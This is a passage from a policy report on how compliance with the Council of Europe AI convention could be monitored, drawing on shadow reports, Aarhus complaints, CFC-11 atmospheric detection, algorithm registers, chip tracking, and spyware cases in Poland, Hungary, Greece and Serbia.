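Building the same thing for AI and democracy would be hard. Software companies could consult a list of governments that use AI against their opponents, but a company that turned away a listed government would lose a contract, and it usually would not have faced a penalty for accepting. Lenders would also have little reason to react, since a government that profiles voters is no less likely to repay its debts.

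Agence Europe's *Council of Europe report welcomes progress in fight against corruption in Poland* recalls that the EU froze payments to Poland over concerns about its courts. The Court of Justice also imposed a daily fine over a later law on disciplining judges. By 2023 Poland had replaced the Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber and narrowed some disciplinary rules, so the financial pressure may have had some effect, but it did not bring back a judicial council elected by judges. A government can gain more from keeping control of the courts than it loses from a large fine, much as the tariff model of Downs and colleagues would predict.

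Poland is only one case, and the EU and GRECO were pressing it at the same time. Still, the changes it made before 2023 are easier to connect with the EU's court and money than with GRECO's letters. This agrees with what Hoffman and colleagues found about enforcement clauses.

### Peer review under the AI convention

The AI convention has no enforcement powers, so a peer review under it would depend on other institutions to act on its findings. The EU has such institutions for its members and for countries that hope to join. A finding that a government had used AI to weaken its courts could support a case at the EU's Court of Justice or a decision to withhold EU funds. Canada, Japan, Uruguay and the United States have also signed the convention but face no equivalent institutions. Their governments could disregard a critical review with few consequences unless their own voters, judges or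 journalists took it up.

If the convention had few parties, governments would also have a reason to review each other gently. GRECO can draw its teams from 48 countries. If the AI convention entered into force with five parties, a team of three would have to come from the other four, and each government would soon be reviewing those that had just reviewed it.

The EU's position is even more awkward. If the Conference of the Parties adopts reviews by majority, the 27 votes the EU wants could decide a review of the EU itself. The parties would also have to settle whether reviewers should go to Brussels, since the EU ratified the treaty, or to the national capitals, since national governments run the police, courts and elections.

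## Shadow reports and complaints from civil society

When reviewers need to be told about a breach, they usually depend on an organisation in the country itself. The organisation can submit a shadow report, which is its own account of the country's compliance alongside the government's, or it can complain about a particular breach. Both are what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire alarms, so they depend on people who notice a breach and can safely report it.

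### How a shadow report reaches a committee

According to guidance from NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad, a group preparing a shadow report collects evidence, often with volunteers entering it into a database, and then writes up its analysis and recommendations in the order of the treaty's articles. The report can add to the government's account or dispute it. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *CEDAW Shadow Report GEM* (2023), a guide for women's organisations, explains that a group can take part even if the government has sent no report, so a government cannot keep a committee from considering its country by reporting late.

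Before each session, the UN committees publish notes with deadlines and word limits for submissions. Organisations can submit a report before the committee draws up its written questions and again before it meets the government's delegation. They can also brief the members in formal and informal meetings. During the meeting with the delegation, the committees on racial discrimination and women's rights let accredited national human rights institutions speak, but not NGOs. These institutions are state bodies with a legal mandate to protect rights, and those with full accreditation must be independent of the government.

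The UN human rights treaties did not provide for most of the role that civil society now plays in monitoring. *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* (Takata, 2024) recounts that the committees first argued over whether they could use outside information at all. Members were advised not to mention NGO documents, and organisations had to approach them privately. The committees officially recognised NGO participation only in the 1990s. The AI convention does not mention shadow reports either, but its Conference of the Parties may co-operate with stakeholders and hold public hearings, so the parties could accept such reports from the start.

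### Who writes shadow reports

The most detailed figures come from the UN women's rights convention. Governments submitted 182 reports between 2007 and 2014, and organisations sent the committee 1,026 shadow reports in response, more than five per government report. About a third came from domestic organisations and the rest from international ones, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary of research by Creamer and Simmons.

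The number of shadow reports per government report has risen under all four treaties that Creamer and Simmons examined, most sharply under the women's convention and the covenant on civil and political rights. The UN has posted shadow reports reliably only since about 2007, so some of the earlier growth may reflect better record-keeping. But many domestic reports come from coalitions, so a simple count understates how many groups took part.

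Creamer and Simmons describe the domestic reports as critical, and their examples support this. Argentine organisations told the women's committee that male staff were abusing women in prison, which the government's report had scarcely mentioned. In Ecuador, a foundation that treats victims of violence gave an account of ill-treatment in detention that conflicted with the government's, and the torture committee noted the discrepancy in its concluding observations.

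Some governments object to the committees' reliance on this material. In the UN's 2020 review of the system, Armenia, China, Singapore and Thailand were among the critics, and Bulgaria warned of an "ambience of mistrust". Creamer and Simmons accept that information from organisations is often unverified and that relying on it too heavily could make governments less willing to listen.

### Tracing a submission into the findings

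A researcher can follow a point through the government's report, the shadow report, the committee's questions, the record of the dialogue and the concluding observations. If the government left the point out and the committee later raises it in terms similar to the shadow report's, the shadow report is a likely source. In 2018, three NGOs sent the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights a joint report on threats to human rights defenders in South Africa, including those working on mining. According to ISHR's *Engaging prior to the Treaty Body review*, the report contributed to a separate paragraph with three recommendations in the committee's observations. ISHR trains activists to use the UN system, so it has an interest in publicising successes.

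Larger studies count how often submissions and recommendations match. Tentatively, an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the concerns that organisations raise with the children's rights committee reappear in its observations. McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, compared 2,448 civil society recommendations with those that governments made to each other at the UN. The governments' recommendations reflected 67 percent of the civil society ones, but only 27 percent closely.

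A recommendation that loosely matches a civil society request can be much broader than the request. Amnesty International asked Bahrain to allow demonstrations for election purposes, and Japan recommended that Bahrain guarantee freedom of expression, association and peaceful assembly. McMahon counted this as a general match. Similarly, a demand to stop using face recognition at opposition rallies could become a recommendation to respect freedom of assembly, which almost any government can accept.

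Governments also accept these recommendations less readily. An earlier study by Lawrence Moss, reported by McMahon, found that governments under review accepted 38 percent of the recommendations that corresponded to civil society concerns and 57 percent of the others, perhaps because organisations raise harder subjects. Expert committees seem to give organisations more influence. *Advancing, Retreating or Stepping on Each Other’s Toes*, which is based on interviews and an Australian case study, concluded that organisations had more opportunities to shape recommendations in expert committees than in the governments' review.

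These matches don't prove influence, because committee members also read newspapers, UN documents and their own earlier findings. Takata therefore counted how often members of three committees explicitly cited an outside source when questioning governments. Members named national human rights institutions, but attributed information from NGOs to "reliable sources" or to organisations in general. For instance, after Gambia's human rights commission addressed the women's committee, a member asked whether the government would carry out a study that the commission had recommended.

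Takata thinks the committees are right to leave NGOs unnamed. Naming a single organisation invites an argument about its reliability and may expose it to reprisals. When a member of the Human Rights Committee cited Amnesty International in 1991, India's delegation called the organisation's report "one-sided and not impartial". But when NGOs are unnamed, outsiders cannot easily check where a question came from. *Women's Rights and Gender Equality* (2026) presents a partial remedy, a dashboard that uses AI to bring together government reports, shadow reports and the women's committee's observations. Its pilot covers only recommendations on gender-based violence.

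Civil society organisations have also helped to decide what treaties mean. The Human Rights Committee invited comments on a draft of its guidance on the right of peaceful assembly, which it adopted in 2020. Takata counted 400 references to outside submissions by members during the committee's second reading of the draft, of which 176 were to NGOs, including 42 to Amnesty International, and 89 were to governments. In the earlier guidance on the right to life, governments received 248 of 382 references. A similar consultation could help to define "democratic institutions and processes" in the AI convention, although large international organisations would probably dominate it.

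### Whether the press notices

Creamer and Simmons searched the press for articles about treaty reviews to find out whether people at home hear about a committee's criticism. They covered fifteen Latin American countries for the torture convention and ten of those countries for the women's convention. Coverage peaked in the year of the review and was still higher the following year than in the years before the review. Many of the articles criticised the government and drew attention to the committee's recommendations.

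Mexico had the strongest peak in coverage. Coverage also clustered around the women's review in Chile and Venezuela and the torture review in Argentina and Colombia. Creamer and Simmons do not claim that the articles improved anyone's treatment. Mexican legislators cited the women's convention more often than legislators elsewhere in the region, but discrimination and violence against women persisted during the country's first twenty years as a party. Argentina's government passed several reforms after its 2002 review, and legislators often referred to the convention when passing them.

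Creamer and Simmons see this publicity as one reason repeated reporting is associated with better women's rights, though publicity can only work where the press is free to report the criticism.

### Monitoring under the tobacco convention

Civil society organisations can contribute to a framework convention even if it has no expert committee to receive their reports, as they do under the tobacco convention. Article 4 of that convention describes the participation of civil society as essential to the treaty's objective. The Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition campaigners formed during the negotiations, attends the Conference of the Parties as an observer and has published shadow reports under the title *Tobacco Watch*.

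Campaigners also publish the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which concerns the duty in Article 5.3 to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. Groups in each country use public information to answer the same questions, such as whether the government lets companies help draft laws and whether it discloses its meetings with them. The 2023 edition scored 90 countries. Government reports are poor evidence on this duty, since a ministry that has taken the industry's advice is unlikely to report it.

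The common questions make it possible to compare countries, which separate shadow reports rarely allow. But no treaty body has to respond to a bad score, and the method only works for conduct that leaves public traces. The index also depends on large foreign donors, above all Bloomberg Philanthropies. Organisations could score governments on AI in the same way, for example by whether they publish a register of their systems or disclose contracts. Such an index would show which governments withhold information, but not what that information contains.

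### Complaints from victims

A complaint can start a procedure at any time, whereas a shadow report has to wait for the next review. The UN human rights treaties let individuals complain to the committees that monitor them if their government has accepted this option. More than three thousand people have complained to the Human Rights Committee. Complaints must normally come from the victim or someone acting for them, after the victim has tried the remedies available in their own country. The committee then rules on whether the government broke the treaty, but its ruling is not legally binding.

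Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, tested whether the treaty bodies' rulings on complaints change anything in 56 repressive countries that allow such complaints. The outcome was a score for how far governments refrain from torture, extrajudicial killing and enforced disappearance. Rulings arrive four years after the complaint on average, but the delay varies widely, so governments cannot easily predict the timing. A ruling is therefore less likely to coincide with a reform the government had already planned.

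Respect for these rights improved immediately after the committee found a violation, but the improvement did not last. Neither filing a complaint nor a ruling that found no violation had this effect. The improvement came mainly from cases in which a civil society organisation represented the victim. Schoner argues that this is because the committee makes the accusation credible and the organisation makes sure that journalists, other governments and larger campaigning groups hear about it.

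The result could also arise because organisations choose the strongest cases, or work mostly in countries whose governments are more sensitive to criticism. The study drops a country once its score has stayed above the threshold for three years, which happened with 26 countries, so it is better suited to finding short-term effects than lasting ones.

Algeria shows how little a ruling can achieve for the people who sought it. According to an Al Jazeera report quoted by Schoner, the committee had issued 44 decisions on Algerian cases, many about disappearances in the 1990s, and the government had implemented none. The group that represents many of the families says the rulings anger the government because it cares about its image.

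Complaints of this kind would be poorly suited to the AI convention, because a voter who was secretly profiled would not know to complain, and the Human Rights Committee has been reluctant to let organisations complain in their own name.

### Complaints that anyone can bring

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 solves part of this problem. It gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to go to court over them. Article 15 required the parties to set up a non-judicial review of compliance but left open whether the public could start one. At their first meeting, in 2002, the parties decided that the public could, and created a Compliance Committee.

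| | UN Human Rights Committee | Aarhus Compliance Committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may complain** | A victim, or someone acting for the victim | Any person or organisation |
| **Personal harm needed** | Yes | No |
| **Government's consent** | It must ratify a separate protocol | It is covered unless it opts out, for four years at most |
| **Result** | A non-binding ruling | Findings and recommendations, which the parties then consider |

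The committee's nine members do not represent their governments, and environmental organisations can nominate candidates. Complainants do not have to live in the country concerned. They must identify themselves to the committee, but they can ask it to keep their identity confidential if they fear harassment.

The public had sent the committee about 200 complaints by the early 2020s, and the committee had found non-compliance in several dozen cases. Governments can also refer one another to it, but they have done so only a handful of times, a reluctance that Dai's theory predicts. A review that relied only on complaints from other governments would have had almost no cases.

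Countries changed their laws after several of the committee's findings. In 2010 the committee found that going to court over the environment in the United Kingdom was too expensive. Since 2013, courts in England and Wales have capped what the losing side must pay in such cases, initially at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. The European Commission was also suing the United Kingdom over the issue, so the committee's finding was not the only pressure for change.

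A case against the EU took much longer. ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained in 2008 that organisations could hardly ever challenge EU decisions in the EU's courts. The committee upheld the complaint in 2017. The parties had endorsed all its earlier findings of non-compliance, but the EU resisted this one, and the parties postponed their decision for four years. The EU amended its rules in October 2021 without having been sanctioned, and the parties endorsed the finding that month. The AI convention could face similar delays, because the EU will be a powerful party to it too.

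Under a similar procedure, a journalist, an opposition party or a university laboratory could complain that a government had failed to protect its elections from AI, without having to find a voter who had suffered harm. The complainant would still need evidence, and the comparison with Aarhus is weakest here because Aarhus gives anyone a right to request environmental information without giving a reason, while the AI convention gives the general public no such right.

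### Money and safety

Civil society organisations need money to hire the engineers and lawyers who monitor AI systems, but few domestic donors pay for work that embarrasses their own government. Many groups therefore rely on foreign foundations and governments, which makes them easy to portray as agents of foreign interests. Takata notes that some countries have few local groups able to report. International organisations fill only some of the gaps, and heavy reliance on them can look like foreign interference.

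Shadow reports can still be useful where domestic channels are closing. WO=MEN, a Dutch network for gender equality, describes how Argentine groups turned to outside pressure after a new government dismantled official channels. Groups in Nigeria and Jordan work with their governments on some subjects but use shadow reports to speak independently on sensitive ones, such as reproductive rights.

Reporting to an international body can also be dangerous. The UN Secretary-General publishes regular reports on governments that punish people for cooperating with the UN. The Aarhus Convention forbids governments to penalise or harass people who use their rights under it, and in 2021 the parties created a special rapporteur to respond quickly when this happens. That year Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had campaigned against a nuclear power station. The parties suspended Belarus's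 special rights and privileges under the treaty from February 2022, and Belarus withdrew from it that October. The AI convention has no comparable protection.

Some governments set up or finance organisations that look independent and submit flattering reports. Specialists call these organisations GONGOs (government-organised NGOs). McMahon writes that they have in some cases inflated the number of "soft" recommendations at the UN. The evidence is anecdotal and concerns the reviews of China, Cuba and Venezuela. No reliable database identifies these groups, and he considers the problem small relative to the whole process.

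An expert committee can reduce the damage by checking whether independent sources agree, as Takata recommends. This fails if the government has closed the independent groups, because the remaining reports will be friendly to the government and will agree with one another. The parties could also ask each organisation to disclose its funding, but this would give governments a list of groups with foreign donors.

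### Georgia as a test

Georgia signed the AI convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. A month earlier, organisations had begun to register under a new law on the "transparency of foreign influence". The law required any organisation with more than 20 percent of its income from abroad to register as pursuing the interests of a foreign power, or pay heavy fines. The Venice Commission had urged Georgia to repeal the law, and parliament had overridden the president's veto.

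Parliament tightened these rules in April 2025 by passing a Foreign Agents Registration Act, modelled on the American law of the same name, with prison sentences of up to five years. The same month it required government approval for foreign grants. In August 2025 prosecutors had the bank accounts of seven leading organisations frozen in an investigation into alleged sabotage. The seven included the International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy, the country's best-known election monitor, and the Institute for Development of Freedom of Information, which campaigns for access to government records.

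A shadow report on AI in Georgian elections would come from groups such as election monitors, who would notice if fabricated recordings of candidates were spreading, and freedom of information specialists, who would know how to ask which ministry had bought face recognition cameras. These groups would need the consent of the government they were investigating to do this work with foreign money.

The laws on foreign funding would probably not in themselves breach the AI convention, since they do not concern AI. If Georgia ratified, it could therefore report on its AI policy on time, and the Conference would have little independent information from inside the country to compare the report with. Georgians who have moved abroad could still write, and rules like those of the Aarhus committee would give them the right to complain. They would depend on contacts at home for documents, and those contacts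 would take most of the risk.

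## Measurement that does not depend on a government's word

Some breaches leave traces that outsiders can collect from a distance. The best-documented example comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that obliges its parties to stop producing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

### A gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11 is one of these chemicals, and manufacturers used much of it to make insulating foam. The treaty required production to end worldwide by 2010, and governments reported almost none from 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall gradually as the remaining stock ran down.

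Scientists can estimate emissions of a gas without relying on reports from its producers. They measure how its concentration changes at remote sites and add back the amount the atmosphere destroys. If a molecule of CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, the atmosphere destroys a little over 4 parts per trillion a year at the mid-2000s concentration of about 250 parts per trillion. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, so new emissions must have replaced the rest.

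By 2015–2017 the fall in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed to 1.0 part per trillion a year. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012.

They then tested innocent explanations. Unusual air movements in the stratosphere could account for at most half of the calculated rise. These movements also could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which pointed to a source in the north. Old foam was an unlikely source, because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn readings of CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia, which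 they had not done before 2013. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Finding the source

The Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, then bought chemical samples from Chinese suppliers online and had them tested. It reported that foam makers were using CFC-11 and estimated China's emissions at 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year. According to the agency, new building standards and the phase-out of a substitute had raised the substitute's price, so firms went back to the banned gas.

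The Chinese delegation told the treaty's meeting in July 2018 that the NGO had made "baseless accusations" and collected evidence illegally, but it praised the scientific rigour of the atmospheric study (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). A government can attack an NGO's methods and motives much more easily than it can dismiss air samples from Hawaii.

Between August and October 2018, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them, and also found two production sites with 29.9 tonnes in total. That November, according to Yang, China described its own system for monitoring such chemicals as "extremely weak".

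Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the gas more precisely. They used measurements from two stations downwind of China, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma, a small Japanese island. When polluted air passes a station, the concentration jumps for hours or days. The team used weather data to simulate where each plume came from, then estimated the emissions that would produce the measured jumps. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* puts the increase at around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces. The 29.9 tonnes that inspectors had found were less than half a percent of one year's increase.

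### The response and the fall in emissions

The parties discussed the findings at once because their meetings were already scheduled. In November 2018 delegates from nearly 150 parties unanimously adopted a decision on the problem, according to the treaty's staff (Ozone Secretariat 2018). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* ordered reports from the treaty's scientific and technical panels and asked every party to disclose possible deviations from compliance, but it did not name China. A year later the parties went further and asked any government that learned it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances "without undue delay" (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*).

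China put all 16 makers of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, under 24-hour on-site supervision, according to gov.cn's *Environmental authority promises stronger fight against ozone depletion* (2019). China also began installing online monitoring in their plants.

The instruments that had exposed the breach also recorded its end. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000, about the level before the rise. CFC-11 readings at Mauna Loa were no longer linked to pollution from eastern Asia. Eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021).

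Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall to tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere, and they rule out the pandemic as the cause because emissions had already fallen by the end of 2019. The evidence that enforcement caused the fall is mainly its timing, but it is much stronger than any evidence available for the human rights treaties, because nobody had to rely on a government's account of the breach or the remedy. The treaty's scientific panel expects the episode to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*).

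### Why it worked, and where the same method has stalled

CFC-11 escapes from factories and foam whether or not anyone reports it, and the wind carries it to monitoring stations outside the suspected country's control. Scientists knew that without new production, emissions could only decline. The treaty provided a forum that met every year and had its own scientific advisers. Funding was also at stake, since Japan remarked that if some developing countries were still producing the gas, it might be difficult to keep paying into the fund that helps such countries comply.

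The Chinese government could also act without admitting that it had broken the rules on purpose. The offenders were mostly small and medium-sized firms, and the central government had its own reasons to stop them. A government that uses AI against its opposition is itself the offender, so it would have to stop its own conduct.

Even under these conditions, scientists did not publish evidence of the rise until five years after it began in 2013. They attributed only about 60 percent of the global rise to eastern China and never located the rest, because too few stations were near the other possible sources.

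Measurement does not guarantee a response, as another gas, HFC-23, shows. This potent greenhouse gas is mostly a by-product of making a refrigerant. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that scientists would expect emissions of 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year, given known sources and the controls governments report, but that atmospheric measurements implied about 14,200 tonnes in 2023. The gap has persisted for years. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

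Negotiators at the same meeting failed to agree on new measuring stations. The treaty's advisers had proposed five priority regions, including southern Asia, southern Africa and the Middle East. By July, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting or discussing a station (Ozone Secretariat, *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol*, 2026). The negotiators could not settle the operating arrangements for host countries, among other issues. Governments decide where the instruments go, so monitoring of this kind still needs their consent.

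### Climate reports and measured methane

Climate treaties combine reports with measurement more loosely. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which builds on the UN climate convention, every party must submit a biennial transparency report that lists its emissions and describes its progress towards the target it chose. The first reports were due by the end of 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Fewer than 100 of the 195 parties met the deadline. The second reports are due by the end of 2026.

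Technical experts then review each report. They check whether the government followed the common rules and suggest improvements, but they do not measure emissions themselves, and the rules forbid them to judge whether the government's target or policies are adequate. Governments can also question one another in a further session. The agreement describes the system as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive".

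An honest emissions inventory can still be badly wrong because officials usually multiply a count of activities by an average emission rate, such as the number of gas wells by the typical leak per well. A few broken valves or unlit flares can emit far more than the average. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined measurements from American oil and gas sites and estimated that methane emissions were about 60 percent above the official inventory. In 2025, the International Energy Agency used satellite data and other evidence to estimate that the world's methane emissions from energy were about 80 percent higher than governments had reported.

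Satellites can locate the largest methane leaks, and the UN Environment Programme now uses them to alert governments and companies. In October 2025 it reported that the share of alerts receiving a response had risen from 1 percent to 12 percent in a year. The rate is low partly because the rules for methane differ from those for CFC-11. Making CFC-11 was forbidden, so any new production was a breach. Methane also comes from cattle, wetlands and lawful industry, and the Paris Agreement sets no national methane limits, so a high reading may embarrass a government without showing that it broke a duty.

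### Public registers of government algorithms

Unlike gas emissions, the use of software can't be measured in the air, but some misuse of AI leaves traces that outsiders can examine, as when specialists find spyware on a phone or an AI company publishes a report on abuse of its models. For routine government use, the closest equivalent to an emissions inventory is a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022. A typical entry gives the system's purpose, the agency responsible, the data it uses and how staff supervise it.

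Auditors have found large gaps in government registers of AI systems. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5 percent of them in the national register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half. The United Kingdom made registration compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but its register held only 33 records in January 2025. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that 15 of 20 federal agencies had submitted inventories with gaps or errors.

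These results come from democracies with independent auditors, and neglect probably explains most of the missing entries. The Dutch register would have looked complete if someone outside the ministries had not made a separate count. A government that wanted to hide a system could leave it out, and the systems of most concern are often exempt anyway. The EU's AI Act puts database entries on law enforcement, migration and border control in a section closed to the public. A register also records a system's declared purpose, so officials could list a tool as fraud detection and use it to pick out critics.

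### Access to platform data

Social media companies hold records that a government cannot edit. If a ministry runs thousands of fake accounts before an election, the platform's data may show when they were created, how they coordinated and how many people saw their posts. Like the station on Jeju, the platform collects evidence outside the suspected government's control.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these companies to let qualified researchers use publicly accessible data, and since October 2025 researchers have also been able to apply for internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that the data will be secure. Their research must concern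 systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. A regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European base, decides on each request. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

Companies have resisted even the simpler kind of access. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used for following public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

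The law also does not cover smaller platforms, a ministry's own computers or most private messages. A study of Georgian elections would probably not qualify, because the risk would lie outside the EU. Researchers who get data can often show that accounts acted together, but they usually need further evidence, such as payments or a leaked contract, to link the accounts to a government.

### Incident databases

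AI incident databases record harms from any kind of AI system in any country. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020, and volunteers and editors compile it largely from press reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches the world's news. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 criteria, such as the severity of the harm and the people affected, so that different countries' records would be comparable.

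Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The figure does not show how much of the increase came from more harm and how much from more use of AI or more press interest. The CFC-11 researchers, by contrast, had a baseline that did not depend on journalists. A country where reporters cannot investigate the interior ministry may have few entries and look safe, so comparisons between countries are especially misleading for democratic erosion. The databases are better at showing what kinds of misuse occur, which helps reviewers know what to ask.

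### Tracking chips and large training runs

Proposals to verify international agreements on AI rely on the physical traces that computing leaves. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks and large amounts of electricity. A few companies design most of these chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, so an authority could in principle register chips when they leave the factory and track them to their owners.

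A chip's location can also be checked by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Such checks would fill a gap in enforcement. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, despite American export controls.

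*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large groups of chips are doing. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods are largely independent, so a state that defeated one might still be caught by another. The paper cautions that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, and that the monitoring itself could be abused.

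These methods suit agreements that limit how powerful a model a country may train. For example, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

Political misuse can stay far below such limits. Suppose that a ministry wants to sort 10 million voters by their likely politics, using about 1,500 words of each person's posts and a free model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Those words come to roughly 2,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. The total is

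10⁷ people × 2,000 tokens × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations = 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about one three-thousandth of the proposed training cap. A single chip sustaining 300 trillion operations a second would finish in just over twelve days. The ministry could rent the chip from a cloud company, whose billing records would show a two-week rental but probably nothing about the voters.

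## How the use of AI against democratic institutions has come to light

Most of what the public knows about governments using software against their opponents comes from people outside those governments who obtained a phone, a leaked document or a company's records. The cases below affected elections, courts, independent media and other institutions that the drafters of the AI convention listed in paragraph 46. Only some involved AI as the treaty defines it, but the others are still useful because a ministry that hides spyware would probably hide an AI system in much the same way.

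The sample includes only cases that came to light, so it can show how exposure happens but not how often. The real average delay before exposure is probably longer than in these cases.

### Spyware on the phones of opponents

Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to a phone's messages, microphone and camera. It copies data but infers nothing from it, so it is not an AI system under the treaty's definition. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began using it in 2017.

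In December 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the Associated Press revealed that someone had used Pegasus spyware against a Polish lawyer, a prosecutor and an opposition politician. The politician, Krzysztof Brejza, was running his party's parliamentary campaign in 2019 when attackers hacked his phone 33 times. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages during that campaign. The prosecutor, Ewa Wrzosek, had her phone examined after Apple warned her of an attack.

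To detect spyware, a forensic laboratory needs the phone or a backup of its data. Phones record which programs ran, how much data each one sent and which links the owner opened. Investigators compare these records with traces from earlier infections, such as the names of the spyware's processes and the addresses of its servers. A match identifies the spyware and often the dates. Investigators infer the customer from the choice of victims and from the fact that NSO sells only to governments.

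Examining phones for traces of spyware misses many infections. Android phones keep fewer useful records than iPhones, spyware makers learn to erase traces, and nobody examines the phone of a victim who suspects nothing. In 2018 Citizen Lab found signs of a Pegasus operator in Poland by scanning the internet for the program's servers, but the scan could not identify the operator's targets, and the first victims were not found until three years later.

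The full scale of the surveillance emerged only after the government lost power. In April 2024 the new justice minister reported that the Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. A parliamentary committee then questioned 77 witnesses and wrote a 700-page report (naTemat.pl, *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej*). The committee concluded that the purchase of Pegasus and its use against the government's opponents were illegal (Gazeta.pl, *Komisja przyjęła raport końcowy ws. Pegasusa*). It sent prosecutors eleven notifications of suspected crimes, and its chair named four former officials as politically responsible, including the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro (Rzeczpospolita, *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa*, 2026). Another of the four, Bogdan Święczkowski, later headed the Constitutional Tribunal and was recently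 suspended from that post over a separate matter (Monroy, *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, 2026). Politicians from the former governing party call the report political revenge.

The bureau that ran Pegasus did not fully control it. Poland's Internal Security Agency found that NSO kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones, and that the bureau lacked passwords for many administrator accounts (Smalley, 2026, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*). An inspector who demanded the bureau's records would probably have received an incomplete account.

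Surveillance in Hungary came to light through a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected. A network of journalists and Amnesty International published findings based on the list in July 2021. About 300 of the numbers were Hungarian. Amnesty's laboratory found that NSO's Pegasus spyware had been used to spy on the phone of Szabolcs Panyi, an investigative journalist, for seven months in 2019. A member of parliament from the governing party later confirmed that the interior ministry had bought the spyware. Hungary's data protection authority reported in January 2022 that it had found no unlawful use, since the authorities had approved the surveillance on national security grounds.

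In 2016, three years before the attack on Panyi, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary's surveillance law lacked adequate safeguards, partly because a minister rather than a judge authorised the surveillance. But the court had no way of learning about the attack.

Greek targets were identified faster. In 2021 someone infected the phone of the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis with Predator, spyware that competes with Pegasus. Citizen Lab confirmed the infection in March 2022, and a Greek news site reported it in April. That June a European Parliament service that checks members' phones found an unopened Predator link on the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who by then led Greece's socialist party. The Greek intelligence service had separately tapped his calls, and its director and the prime minister's chief aide resigned in August. The government denied using Predator, and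 in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence linking a state agency to it, so the operator's identity remains disputed.

In Serbia, the journalist Slaviša Milanov handed over his phone during a police stop in February 2024 and afterwards noticed that its settings had changed. Amnesty International found that the police had unlocked the phone with a tool from the Israeli company Cellebrite and that someone had installed previously unknown spyware on it. Its December 2024 report attributed the spyware to Serbia's intelligence agency, which rejected the findings. Cellebrite then stopped some Serbian customers from using its products.

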